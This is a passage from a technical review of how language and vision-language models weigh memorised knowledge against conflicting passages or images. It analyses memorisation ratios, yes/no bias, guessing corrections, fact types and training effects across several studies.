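The researchers asked each question with and without the image. A response counted as the original answer if it matched the model's answer without the image, and as the substitute if it correctly described the image. A program scored the yes-no and multiple-choice answers by exact match, while human annotators judged the open ones by meaning.

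To check that the scenes conflicted with what the models had learned, the researchers asked the models whether each scene was possible according to common sense. The models answered "no" for between 80.5 per cent (GPT-4o) and 99.2 per cent (LLaVA-1.5-13B) of the scenes. This is a weak check because scenes such as a waitress signing a bill in a kitchen are possible. It is also a yes-no question, so a model that tends to answer "no" will seem to have more conflicts than it does.

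Across nine models, about 20 per cent of responses relied on memory instead of the image. This ratio was about 24 per cent when the unusual element was an action and 13 per cent when it was a place, perhaps because a background gives more visual clues than an action. All nine models had their highest ratio on yes-no questions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 43.6 per cent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models and for people.

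| | Yes-no | Multiple-choice | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat-9.6B | 69.8 | 80.5 | 89.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.6 | 88.0 | 82.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 73.3 | 92.5 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Human annotators | 93.0 | 99.7 | 91.7 |

GPT-4o correctly named the action or place in 97.9 per cent of open questions, yet failed to confirm it in a quarter of yes-no questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory when questions are simple. But people also did worse on yes-no than on multiple-choice questions, so some of the pictures may be ambiguous.

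### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all nine models. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 newer ones in *CounterCount*, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly with reasoning switched off. They made 554 pairs of images, each with an ordinary picture and a copy edited to show the wrong number of some part, such as a car with six wheels. The models had to say how many wheels the car had. The table gives the average percentages for the edited images and the memorisation ratio calculated from them.

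| Format | Usual number | Number shown | Other | M_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 39.1 | 49.5 | 11.4 | 44 |
| Open | 39.3 | 46.8 | 13.9 | 46 |

Switching from multiple-choice to open questions made almost no difference to the memorisation ratio, which is high for both. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the right option for 96.9 per cent of the ordinary images but only 47.5 per cent of the edited ones. People scored 97.5 per cent on the edited images, so the task itself is easy.

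The study did not test whether the models could give the usual number without an image, so it assumes that they knew it. It also left out yes-no questions, so it does not show whether newer models still have unusually high ratios in that format.

### How guessing changes the ratio

The ratio can differ between formats even if a model relies on memory equally in all of them. A guess on a yes-no question always matches either the remembered answer or the evidence, so it counts towards the ratio, while a guess on an open question usually matches neither and is left out.

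Suppose that a share g of yes-no responses are guesses, split evenly between the two answers, and that the ratio among the remaining responses is m. The observed ratio is then

M_observed = (1 − g)m + g/2.

If m is 20 per cent and g is 40 per cent, the observed ratio is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2, or 32 per cent. The table shows what happens to 100 responses from this model in each format, assuming that guesses spread evenly over the four options and that guesses on open questions never match either answer.

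| Format | Original | Substitute | Other | M_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no | 32 | 68 | 0 | 32% |
| Four options | 22 | 58 | 20 | 27.5% |
| Open | 12 | 48 | 40 | 20% |

Only the open format gives the true ratio. To recover it from yes-no answers, the tester can rearrange the formula:

m = (M_observed − g/2) / (1 − g).

Even guessing always pulls the ratio towards 50 per cent, so it lowers ratios that are above 50.

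The correction requires an estimate of g, which can't be calculated from yes-no answers alone. Multiple-choice questions can help because they include distractors, options that match neither the memory nor the evidence. If two of the four options are distractors, half of all random guesses will land on them, so g is about twice the share of responses that chose a distractor. Alzahrani and colleagues' models gave "other" answers in 11.4 per cent of multiple-choice responses, which suggests that at most 23 per cent were random guesses. Removing these guesses would lower the ratio only from 44 to 43 per cent.

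This method does not detect every kind of guess. A model may rule out the distractors and then choose at random between the two options that remain. Guesses on open questions can also match the remembered answer, especially when the model has a default answer, as Pythia-12B seemed to with "actor".

### A tendency to answer "yes" or "no"

Guessing is a poor explanation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 43.6 per cent, because the model would have had to guess on 87 per cent of the questions to reach that figure without relying on memory.

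A further test by Liu and colleagues points to a better explanation. In the original yes-no questions, the image always supported "yes" and common sense usually supported "no", so the researchers wrote a second set with the answers reversed. For the picture of the waitress signing a bill, the new question was whether she was washing dishes. A model that relied on common sense would say "yes", but the correct answer from the image was "no".

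The table compares the two sets. The ratios in the first column, except Claude's, are calculated from accuracy by assuming that every wrong answer was a plain "no". All figures are percentages.

| Model | M_R, image supports "yes" | M_R, image supports "no" | Estimated tendency | Corrected M_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 1.3 | 42.3 towards "no" | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 25.1 | 4.6 | 20.5 towards "no" | 5.8 |
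| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 26.7 | 20.8 | 5.9 towards "no" | 22.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 29.4 | 26.5 | 2.9 towards "no" | 27.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat-9.6B | 30.2 | 31.5 | 1.3 towards "yes" | 30.6 |
| BLIP-2-12B | 60.7 | 18.8 | 41.9 towards "no" | 32.4 |

The last two columns come from a simple model of the bias. Suppose that a model says "no" in a share b of responses regardless of the image, and has a true ratio of m in the rest. Then

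M_R (image supports "yes") = (1 − b)m + b,

M_R (image supports "no") = (1 − b)m.

The difference between the two ratios is b, and dividing the second ratio by 1 − b gives m. For a model that tends to say "yes", the two equations are swapped.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the reversed questions still caused many failures, which is true of the open models. But Claude's ratio fell from 43.6 per cent to 1.3 per cent, so most of its original ratio probably reflects a tendency to answer "no". The same probably applies to much of GPT-4o's ratio. Random guessing would have raised a model's ratio on both the original and the reversed questions. If Claude had guessed "yes" and "no" equally often, half of its guesses would have counted towards the ratio, so it could have guessed in no more than 3 per cent of its responses to the reversed questions.

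The corrected figures are rough because they assume that a model relies on memory equally in both sets, and because the reversed set counts only questions the model answered "yes" without the image. The tendency may also come partly from the model being strict. To confirm that a waitress in a kitchen is signing a bill, a model has to accept the waitress, the kitchen and the bill, so doubt about any one of them is enough for a "no".

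A test should therefore contain equal numbers of questions on which the evidence supports "yes" and "no". But balancing does not remove the distortion. With equal halves, the combined ratio is

(1 − b)m + b/2,

which is the guessing formula with b in place of g. Claude's combined ratio would be about 22 per cent, still roughly ten times the corrected one. Reporting the two halves separately is better because it lets readers see the tendency and correct for it.

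Testers can't assume which answer a model will favour. Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes-no questions because earlier research had found that vision models tend to say "yes", the opposite of what Claude did here. For text, Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal documents, sometimes as a choice between two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and sometimes as a yes-no question about the first option. On the English tasks, GPT-4o rejected the first option in 37 per cent of responses when given both options and 63 per cent when asked the yes-no question. The other four models also rejected it more often in the yes-no version, but the German and Polish tasks showed no clear pattern.

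Braun attributes the English results to a bias towards the word "no", whatever it means in context. The evidence is that four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed with a statement. However, this compares "no" with the wrong option, because answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means choosing "valid", the first option. GPT-4o had chosen the first option 2,129 times in the two-option version, so a consistent model would have answered "no" equally often. GPT-4o did so only 1,476 times, and the other models also answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first option.

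A tendency to reject whatever statement the question contains would fit these results better. So would a preference for the first option in the two-option version, since Braun always listed the same option first.

### Option order and distractors

Multiple-choice questions avoid the words "yes" and "no", but a model may favour an option because of its position in the list. If the remembered answer always came first, a preference for the first option would look like reliance on memory. Liu et al. and Alzahrani et al. both shuffled the options. This stops the preference from consistently favouring one source, but the affected answers still act like random guesses and pull the ratio towards 50 per cent. Asking each question again with the two candidates swapped would show how many answers depend on position.

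Distractors have to be plausible. Few models will choose "riding a bike" for a waitress in a kitchen, and if no model chooses the distractors, a four-option question works as a two-option one. Liu and colleagues took their distractors from across the range of plausibility, while Alzahrani and colleagues used numbers close to the usual count and to the count shown.

The option list also puts the remembered answer into the prompt. This could make models more likely to keep that answer, as happened when Kortukov and colleagues added it to their documents.

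*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also compares question formats. Its dataset, MMKC-Bench, has 1,573 items of three kinds. In each, the evidence is an image with a false description. The description misidentifies the thing pictured (the Empire State Building is called the Eiffel Tower), gives a false fact about it (a wrong birth year for Elon Musk) or misinterprets a gesture or symbol. Each multiple-choice question offers the remembered answer, two false answers and an unrelated one. In the main test, the evidence supports only one of the false answers.

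The table gives memorisation ratios calculated from the published shares, with multiple-choice first and open questions second.

| Type of conflict | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 84 / 77 | 54 / 76 | 88 / 97 |
| Fact | 51 / 30 | 51 / 34 | 56 / 43 |
| Gesture or symbol | 77 / 21 | 73 / 64 | 67 / 90 |
| All items | 69 / 52 | 54 / 57 | 71 / 73 |

Jia and colleagues say that the overall trends are the same in both formats, which is true in that all three models kept the remembered answer more often than they adopted the supplied one. Every model also gave other answers more often on open questions, with the share rising from 3 to 15 per cent for Qwen and from 7 to 22 per cent for GPT-4o mini. This lowered the retention rate for all three models, but the ratio fell clearly only for Qwen.

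The breakdown by type is less consistent. Qwen's ratio for gestures and symbols was 21 per cent on open questions and 77 per cent on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing can't explain the higher figure, because it could not raise a ratio above 50 per cent. Seeing the remembered answer in the list may have helped Qwen to recall it. But this is the smallest group, with 147 items, and open answers about the meaning of a gesture are hard to score. GPT-4o mini's ratio of 90 per cent in the same group covers only half of its responses.

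For facts, all three multiple-choice ratios are close to 50 per cent. The models may have chosen at random between the two candidates, or they may have consistently answered from memory for some kinds of fact and from the text for others. Asking each question several times would distinguish these cases, because the answers would vary only if the models were choosing at random.

A list of options also gives the model no way to refuse or make a correction. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice test, five recent models adopted the document's answer in most responses on every dataset except FaithEval, whose false claims are easy to spot. The models attempted about 80 per cent of the open-ended tasks when the false document was very implausible and nearly all of them when it was highly plausible. Almost all of this difference came from refusals by Claude Sonnet 5, which a multiple-choice ratio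 would not show.

### Could shallow reading explain the difference?

Models may also use the evidence less when a question looks simple. Liu and colleagues traced which parts of the input most influenced LLaVA-1.5-13B in a few examples, and found that the image had little influence when the model answered wrongly. This supports the idea that underusing the evidence can cause errors, but does not show that yes-no questions make models use it less.

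Alzahrani and colleagues tested the idea more directly by blurring everything in the image except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise. Across the 16 models, the share of answers giving the usual number fell by only 4.8 percentage points, though the subject was often still recognisable. The models also made this error far more often when the edit had removed a part (64 to 67 per cent) than when it had added one (22 to 36 per cent), presumably because a missing leg is easier to overlook than an extra one. Shallow reading therefore seems to explain some of the errors.

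Longer reasoning has had mixed results. In four of the models Alzahrani and colleagues tested, it raised accuracy on the edited images by 3.8 points in multiple-choice questions and 4.6 in open ones. But when Liu and colleagues told four older models to think step by step, yes-no accuracy fell in three of them, including a drop from 70.6 to 38.0 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-13B. In the failures they examined, the models had reasoned from common sense to the wrong answer or called the scene impossible. More reasoning can therefore increase the influence of memory rather than that of the image.

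A tendency to say "no" explains the high yes-no ratios of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o better than guessing or shallow reading, either of which should also have raised their ratios on the reversed questions. The cause is less clear for the LLaVA and Qwen models, whose ratios on the original and reversed questions are similar.

An experiment to separate the explanations would use each unusual image alongside an ordinary version of the same scene. For both images, the tester would ask one yes-no question about the usual action and one about the unusual action, and repeat each several times. The tester would also show a close-up of the evidence. The explanations predict different results:

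| Explanation | Ratios when the image supports "yes" and "no" | Repeated questions | Ordinary images | Close-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Both closer to 50% | Answers vary | Errors on both questions | Guessing may fall |
| Tendency to say "no" | High for "yes", low for "no" | Answers stable | Errors mainly where "yes" is right | Little change |
| Shallow reading | Both raised | Mostly stable | Few errors | Ratios fall |
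| Preference for memory | Both raised | Mostly stable | Few errors | Little change |

A model may guess only when the evidence contradicts its memory, so the ordinary images don't fully control for guessing. The tester should also ask open and four-option questions about the same images. If a model correctly describes the waitress signing a bill and then denies it, a failure to see the bill can't explain the denial.

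## Which facts are held against the evidence

Even when the question format stays the same, a model will keep some remembered answers and give up others. Which ones it keeps depends largely on the kind of fact, so a test about capital cities and one about company founders can give very different results for the same model.

### Numbers and names

Longpre and colleagues grouped their different-type swaps, such as the United Nations for Saint Peter, by the types of the original answer and its replacement. On questions with familiar answers, the T5 reader kept dates and numbers more often than names of people, places and organisations. When a name replaced a date or number, the reader gave the original answer rather than the replacement at least 83 per cent of the time. On questions with unfamiliar answers, the memorisation ratio was low for every combination.

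These results seem to depend on whether the substitute could answer the question at all, so they do not show that the reader remembered numbers better than names. A question that begins with "when" or "how many" allows only a date or a number, so a name is obviously wrong, while the answer to a "who" question can be a person, an organisation or a country. The reader also adopted a substitute for a name more often when it was another kind of name than when it was a number. Swapping dates for dates and people for people would be a fairer way to compare how strongly the reader favours its remembered answer for each type.

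### Six kinds of fact

Fouilhé and colleagues compared relations such as "capital of", which link a subject to its answer. They repeated an experiment from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), in which the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for Poland's capital. They added five other relations and ran the experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how often the models gave the original answer, averaged over all 31.

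| Relation | Prompts | Original answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | 193 | 58 |
| Capital city | 47,299 | 30 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22 |
| Book's author | 500 | 18 |
| Company's headquarters | 500 | 7 |
| Company's founder | 203 | 7 |

These figures are retention rates, not memorisation ratios, and they include facts that a model had never learned. To see how much this mattered, the researchers removed the false statement and had each model complete a sentence such as "The capital of Hungary is". Across all six relations, recall rose from 13 per cent in the smallest Pythia model to 53 per cent in the largest, and reached 78 per cent in the Ministral-3 base models. Some small models could not name a single author, so their retention on that relation was low because they had no fact to recall, not because they followed the text instead.

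A rough correction is to divide the retention rate by the recall rate. For example, if models could recall a quarter of company founders and never gave the original answer for the rest, a retention rate of 7 per cent would mean they gave it for 28 per cent of the founders they could recall.

A model may have some knowledge of a fact even when it fails to recall the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues left out the false statement and compared the probabilities each model gave to the right answer and to a random wrong one. On every relation, every model gave the right answer the higher probability at least half the time. They take this as evidence that the models had some knowledge of the facts. But guessing would also be right half the time, so the result is good evidence only where the figure was well above 50 per cent.

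All but the smaller models had memorised most of both the official languages and the capitals, so missing knowledge cannot explain the gap between the two. The fame of the subjects cannot explain it either, since both relations are about countries. One possible reason is that a language's name often resembles its country's, as Polish resembles Poland, so the question contains a clue to the original answer. Entity substitution can't remove this clue, because it changes the passage but not the question.

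All six relations need only a single fact. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested models in ten languages on single-fact questions from PopQA and multi-step questions from StrategyQA. The models stuck to their own beliefs against the evidence in an average of 13.4 per cent of cases on PopQA, and significantly more often on StrategyQA. The paper attributes this to the reasoning, but StrategyQA also consists of yes-no questions, so a tendency to favour "yes" or "no" could explain some of the difference.

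### Common and rare subjects

Some countries appear far more often than others in a model's training text. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* found that models kept the true capital more often for the more frequent countries. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this on their 31 models. Not all the training data is public, so they used the frequency of each country's name in a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia and news. They sorted the prompts into ten equal groups by this frequency. The table shows the retention rate in six of the models for the groups with the rarest and most common countries.

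| Model | Rarest countries (%) | Most common countries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 10.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 5.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.4 | 9.3 |

In 17 of the 31 models, retention clearly rose with frequency. Models are more likely to know the capitals of frequently mentioned countries, but this explains only part of the increase. Pythia-12B could recall at least 85 per cent of capitals, so the ones it did not know would fill at most about one and a half of the ten groups. Yet its retention rate was only 34.5 per cent in the fourth group and kept rising to 74.5 per cent in the tenth.

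The effect disappeared in the largest Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so even rare countries may have appeared often enough for the models to store their capitals firmly. Alternatively, how often a country's name appears in ordinary text may be a poor guide to how often it appears in Qwen3's training data.

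A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the original answer in at most 2.4 per cent of responses in any group, which leaves almost no room for the groups to differ. This near-zero rate was specific to the wording of the question. The explanation does not work for Qwen3-Base-14B, whose rate was between 21 and 32 per cent in every group.

The popularity of the substitute also matters, but studies disagree on the direction of the effect. On questions with familiar answers, Longpre and colleagues' reader gave the substitute more often when it was a popular person. With less popular substitutes, it gave the original answer more often, and also more answers that were neither. Popularity made less difference when the answers were unfamiliar. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* reports the opposite effect for capitals, where models adopted the false capital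 less often when it was a common one. The results may differ because a model associates London so strongly with the United Kingdom that it is a particularly bad answer for Poland, whereas a famous person's name may just be easy to produce.

Jeripity Venkata tested whether a subject's popularity affects newer models, using 450 PopQA questions split equally into three groups by the subject's Wikipedia page views. Given a single false sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed it at least 97 per cent of the time in every group. When the models had already answered the question from memory earlier in the conversation, Claude followed the false sentence for 95.3 per cent of obscure subjects but only 71.7 per cent of well-known ones, and Llama 4 Maverick for 84.6 and 53.8 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was nearly the same for both, at 96.0 and 94.5 per cent.

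Some of this difference may again arise because the models did not know the answers. The five models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly without the false sentence, and Jeripity Venkata's main analysis did not control for whether these answers were correct. The obscure group therefore probably contained more guesses, which a false sentence can change more easily.

### Facts that change and facts that people dispute

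If a model has learned several answers to the same question, it seems natural to expect a document to override them easily, but Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, found the reverse. They used editing records to identify the three types of fact that Augenstein distinguishes:

- **Static facts** had never been edited in Wikidata.
- **Temporal facts** had been edited more than once, which the researchers took as a sign that the fact changes over time.
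- **Disputable facts** came from controversial Wikipedia articles in which editors had repeatedly reversed each other's changes.

Each question came with two versions of a Wikipedia passage, supporting different answers. For the static and temporal facts, one version was genuine and the other replaced the answer with a similar entity. A model was "stubborn" if it repeated its closed-book answer when the passage supported another, and "persuaded" if it switched to the passage's answer. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B and a memorisation ratio calculated from them.

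| Type of fact | Questions | Stubborn (%) | Persuaded (%) | M_R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 2,500 | 6.2 | 78.4 | 7 |
| Temporal | 2,495 | 9.4 | 61.0 | 13 |
| Disputable | 694 | 9.4 | 63.8 | 13 |

The two other models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, showed the same pattern. Mistral-7B's ratio was 7 per cent for static facts and 12 per cent for temporal facts, and Qwen2-7B's was 10 per cent and 14 per cent.

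The ratio captures only part of the difference between temporal and static facts. For Llama-2-7B, temporal facts had 17 percentage points fewer persuaded responses than static ones, but only 3 points more stubborn ones. Most of the drop was instead matched by a rise in responses that gave neither the passage's answer nor the model's own. Passages about changing facts may be harder to read, for instance because they mention several holders of the same office.

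Marjanović and colleagues then examined what predicted how far a passage shifted the model's answers. For Llama-2-7B on temporal facts, the number of edits correlated at −0.27 with this shift, compared with 0.10 for the subject's popularity. Augenstein, a co-author, later described a fact's changeability as the strongest and most consistent sign that a passage will fail to change a model's answer, ahead of popularity.

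That summary of the ranking is fair, but the predictors together explained only about 14 per cent of the variation. The models were small, and the researchers expect the effect to be weaker in larger ones. Without a passage, none of the models answered more than about 13 per cent of the static or temporal questions correctly, so most of the answers they kept despite the evidence were wrong, and many were probably guesses.

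The researchers' explanation is that a passage has to overcome several competing answers instead of one. In support, they found that before seeing any passage, the models gave lower probability to the passage's answer for temporal and disputable facts than for static ones. But if competing answers fully explained the resistance, a model whose answers varied more should also have been harder to persuade. Marjanović and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and found no relationship between how much the answers varied and how easily the model was persuaded.

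Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MuLan*, started from the opposite hypothesis, that models store changeable facts differently, making those facts easier to update. They found consistent differences in how six models updated changeable and unchangeable facts. Marjanović and colleagues think the studies disagree because they define changeability differently. *MuLan* classifies facts by relation, so every country's president counts as changeable, while *DYNAMICQA* counts the edits to each individual fact.

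Jeripity Venkata's results differ too. When the analysis included both page views and edit counts, only page views predicted resistance to the false sentence. This is probably because PopQA mostly asks about stable facts, such as who directed a film. An edit to a film's entry rarely means that its director has changed, so edit counts are a poor guide to whether the training text contained competing answers. How often the fact appeared in that text could then matter more.

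The edit counts were also less precise than those in *DYNAMICQA*, because they covered everything recorded about the subject. For a question about Rand Paul's father, for example, the count would include every edit to the senator's entry, even updates about his career. Changeability may therefore matter less for stable facts, or this count may have been too crude to detect its effect.

### Subjects shown in a picture

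So far every question has named its subject, but users can also upload a photograph and ask about what it shows. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false written statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the subject either by name or with a picture, using the same written statement for both.

They tested seven open models on celebrities, buildings and artworks. They tested each model only on subjects it could recognise in the picture and facts it could recall without the false statement, whether it was given the name or the picture. This removed at least 93 per cent of the 37,970 items for every model, so the results apply mainly to well-known subjects. The table shows the percentage of answers that three of the models gave from memory, first for named subjects and then for pictured ones.

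| Fact | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building's country | 2.2 / 83.0 | 21.8 / 34.8 | 88.8 / 98.9 |
| Artwork's artist | 5.6 / 37.4 | 3.9 / 52.2 | 25.9 / 74.5 |
| Celebrity's occupation | 9.6 / 24.6 | 25.6 / 60.7 | 48.9 / 77.2 |
| Celebrity's nationality | 4.0 / 14.7 | 26.9 / 29.5 | 49.4 / 70.4 |
| Artwork's location | 4.7 / 4.3 | 3.0 / 7.1 | 8.1 / 17.3 |
| Celebrity's birth year | 2.9 / 2.9 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

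Gemma-3-12B almost always accepted a false country for a building it knew when the building was named, but usually rejected it when shown a picture of the same building. There was no such difference for birth years, where these three models nearly always adopted the false year. This is further evidence that models are not especially likely to keep a remembered number when the substitute is plausible.

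Paraselli and colleagues attribute the gap to how long a model takes to recognise the subject. A model processes its input through a series of layers, and some of the early ones add what it remembers about the subject. When the prompt names the subject, the model quickly links it to the false statement, which suppresses this recall. A picture takes more layers to recognise, so the model makes the link too late, after the early layers have added the remembered fact.

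They tested this by taking the model's internal representation of the picture from a later layer, where recognition was further along, and inserting it at the first layer. If late recognition was the problem, this should have made the model treat the picture more like a name. Remembered answers fell to near the level for named subjects in all three models, although the result was less clear for Ministral-3-8B. They also stopped the model from linking the name to the false statement. The models then leaned more towards the remembered answer, as the explanation predicts.

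Clues in the pictures may also contribute, since the largest gaps are mostly for facts that a viewer might guess from the picture. A building's architecture can suggest its country and a painting's style can suggest the artist, but a portrait does not show a birth year. Paraselli and colleagues considered this for celebrities, since a basketball shirt can reveal an occupation, but argue that the country and the artist are much harder to infer without recognising the subject. Asking the models about buildings they could not identify would show how often they can guess the country from the picture alone.

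The explanation also leaves some cases unexplained. Disabling the early recall layers did not make models more likely to adopt a false birth year, and the researchers suggest that models may store birth years differently or hardly at all. The second possibility is hard to reconcile with the filter, which required each model to recall the year. Gemma-3-27B had little or no gap on most facts, and for artists it kept the remembered answer more often with names (13.1 per cent) than with pictures (6.7 per cent). Its internal activity suggested that it suppressed recall for both names and pictures.

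A picture has a different effect when it shows the evidence instead of the subject. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave models the same conflicting passage either as text or as an image of that text. They tested 13 models on two datasets, keeping only questions to which a model gave the same closed-book answer five times. On each dataset, nine models followed the passage more often when it was an image.

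Most of these differences were small, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image 2.5 times as often as the text on ConflictQA. GPT-4o, however, followed the image more often on ConflictQA and the text more often on the other dataset, and the two LLaVA models followed the text more often on both.

The two studies' results are compatible because the studies turned different parts of the prompt into a picture. In Lee and colleagues' test, the model could still read the subject's name in both the question and the passage. In Paraselli and colleagues' test, it had to recognise the subject before it could tell that the false statement applied. A result for "images" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says whether the picture showed the subject or the evidence.

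### Reweighting by the mix of questions

An average over a question set depends on how many questions of each kind it contains. If kind k makes up a share w_k of the set and has a retention rate of r_k, the overall retention rate is

R = Σ w_k · r_k.

Suppose a tester shows 100 pictures to Gemma-3-12B, asking which country a building is in for 90 of them and what year a celebrity was born for the other 10. The expected retention rate is 0.9 × 83.0 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 75 per cent. With 10 questions about countries and 90 about birth years, it is 11 per cent. If the questions named the building or celebrity, the same change would move the rate only from 2 to 3 per cent.

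The weighting also affects Fouilhé and colleagues' overall figure. The table shows that figure under three sets of weights for their six averages. The last row assumes the average for capitals would be the same with one false capital per country.

| Weighting | Share of capitals (%) | Overall retention rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt counts equally | 96 | 30 |
| Every relation counts equally | 17 | 24 |
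| One prompt per country, other relations unchanged | 10 | 20 |

Fouilhé and colleagues report 24 per cent, an average that gives the 193 prompts about languages as much weight as the 47,299 about capitals. That is sensible for comparing relations, but predicting how a model will behave in a particular system requires weights that match the questions its users ask.

The memorisation ratio needs an extra step because it leaves out other answers. The tester has to reweight the original and substitute shares separately before dividing:

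M_R = Σ w_k · p_o,k / Σ w_k · (p_o,k + p_s,k).

Averaging the ratios themselves would give too much weight to kinds of question with low coverage. The tester also needs to apply the same weights to every model, because a closed-book filter can leave each model with a different mix of questions. In Paraselli and colleagues' test, questions about a building's country were 23 per cent of the items left for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 15 per cent of those left for Gemma-3-12B.

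## Model size and training

Training affects both what a model memorises and how readily it copies from the text it is given, so two models that have memorised the same fact can give different answers when given the same altered passage.

### Good and poor passages in training

Developers train a reader by showing it a question and a passage, then adjusting its weights to make the correct answer more probable. The reader can learn to copy the answer if the passage contains it, but otherwise can improve only by memorising the answer. Poor retrieval during training should therefore produce a reader that relies more on memory.

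Longpre and colleagues trained T5 readers on lower-ranked search results instead of the top one, using two different retrievers. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the higher the memorisation ratio on altered passages. The ratio was lowest when the training passages always contained the answer. But such passages are expensive to collect, so most systems train on whatever the retriever returns.

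A similar effect appears in newer models. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the right subject. Models trained with a larger share of relevant documents scored higher when the test documents supported the correct answer, but lower when the documents supported a wrong answer or when there were no documents. The number of documents in training was constant, so their relevance must have caused the difference.

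Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model has less need to store information that it can read in its context. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the error at or below ρ, given a context of length k. For a longer context of length m that includes the shorter one,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ),

because a model can always ignore the extra text. This proves only that a model could store less, not that it will.

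### Readers trained on many passages

Longpre and colleagues trained their readers on one passage per question. Chen and colleagues trained FiD readers on up to 100 passages per question, then altered every supplied passage that mentioned the answer. The table gives the memorisation ratios, first with as many passages as in training, then with only one. "Answer found" is the share of questions for which at least one retrieved passage contained the answer. All figures except the passage counts are percentages.

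| Passages in training | Natural Questions: answer found | M_R, same number | M_R, one passage | TriviaQA: answer found | M_R, same number | M_R, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 67.1 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 81.7 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 83.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 85.7 | 14.5 | 13.6 |
| 50 | 86.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 87.2 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 88.7 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 87.9 | 8.5 | 13.3 |

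On Natural Questions, the reader trained on 100 passages had a memorisation ratio of only 1.5 per cent when it received a single altered passage, compared with 14.1 per cent for the reader trained on one. Both readers received the same amount of text in the test, so the difference must come from training, not from repetition of the substitute answer across 100 passages.

The evidence from TriviaQA is weaker. The reader trained on 100 passages had a ratio there of 13.3 per cent with one passage and 8.5 per cent with all 100, so volume may have helped a little, but 13.3 is still far below 34.8. Chen and colleagues took the readers trained on 100 passages from FiD's developers and trained the rest themselves, which might explain why the ratio on Natural Questions rises slightly in the last row.

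These experiments can't show whether the number of passages itself matters, because more passages also make it more likely that one contains the answer. Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that including the answer is enough to lower the ratio. Other factors also affect it. With one training passage, the ratio was more than twice as high on TriviaQA as on Natural Questions, even though the answer was present more often on TriviaQA.

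The pattern also held when Chen and colleagues tested each reader on the other dataset. Readers trained on Natural Questions and tested on TriviaQA had a memorisation ratio of 22.9 per cent with one passage and 8.6 per cent with 100. In the other direction, the ratio fell from 20.0 to 5.6 per cent. The readers had therefore learned to use passages in a way that did not depend on the particular questions in their training set.

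### When only some of the passages change

Retrieved passages often disagree, for instance when some are out of date. Chen and colleagues simulated this by replacing the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it, an average of 16.7 out of 100 passages on Natural Questions. The reader model gave the original answer in 52 per cent of responses and the substitute in 25 per cent. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59 and 15 per cent. They conclude that the model uses its memory to break ties.

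Their other results make this doubtful, at least if "memory" means the answers learned from the training questions. When every passage was altered, the ratio on Natural Questions was under 1 per cent for answers that were not in the training set and 4 per cent for those that were. When half the passages were altered, the ratios rose to 62 and 71 per cent. The reader model therefore favoured the original answer even where there was almost no evidence of memorisation.

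Leftover clues to the original answer could explain most of this preference. T5's earlier training on general web text may also have left a weak memory of that answer, enough to make the model favour it when the passages contain both answers, but not enough to produce it when it is missing from them.

A few highly ranked passages can also outweigh all the others in determining the reader's answer. When Chen and colleagues altered every passage except the one that received the most attention, the reader still gave the original answer more often than the substitute, by 41 to 33 per cent. When they left three passages unaltered, the gap widened to 69 against 12 per cent. A tester who alters only some of the passages should therefore report which ones.

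### Training on altered passages

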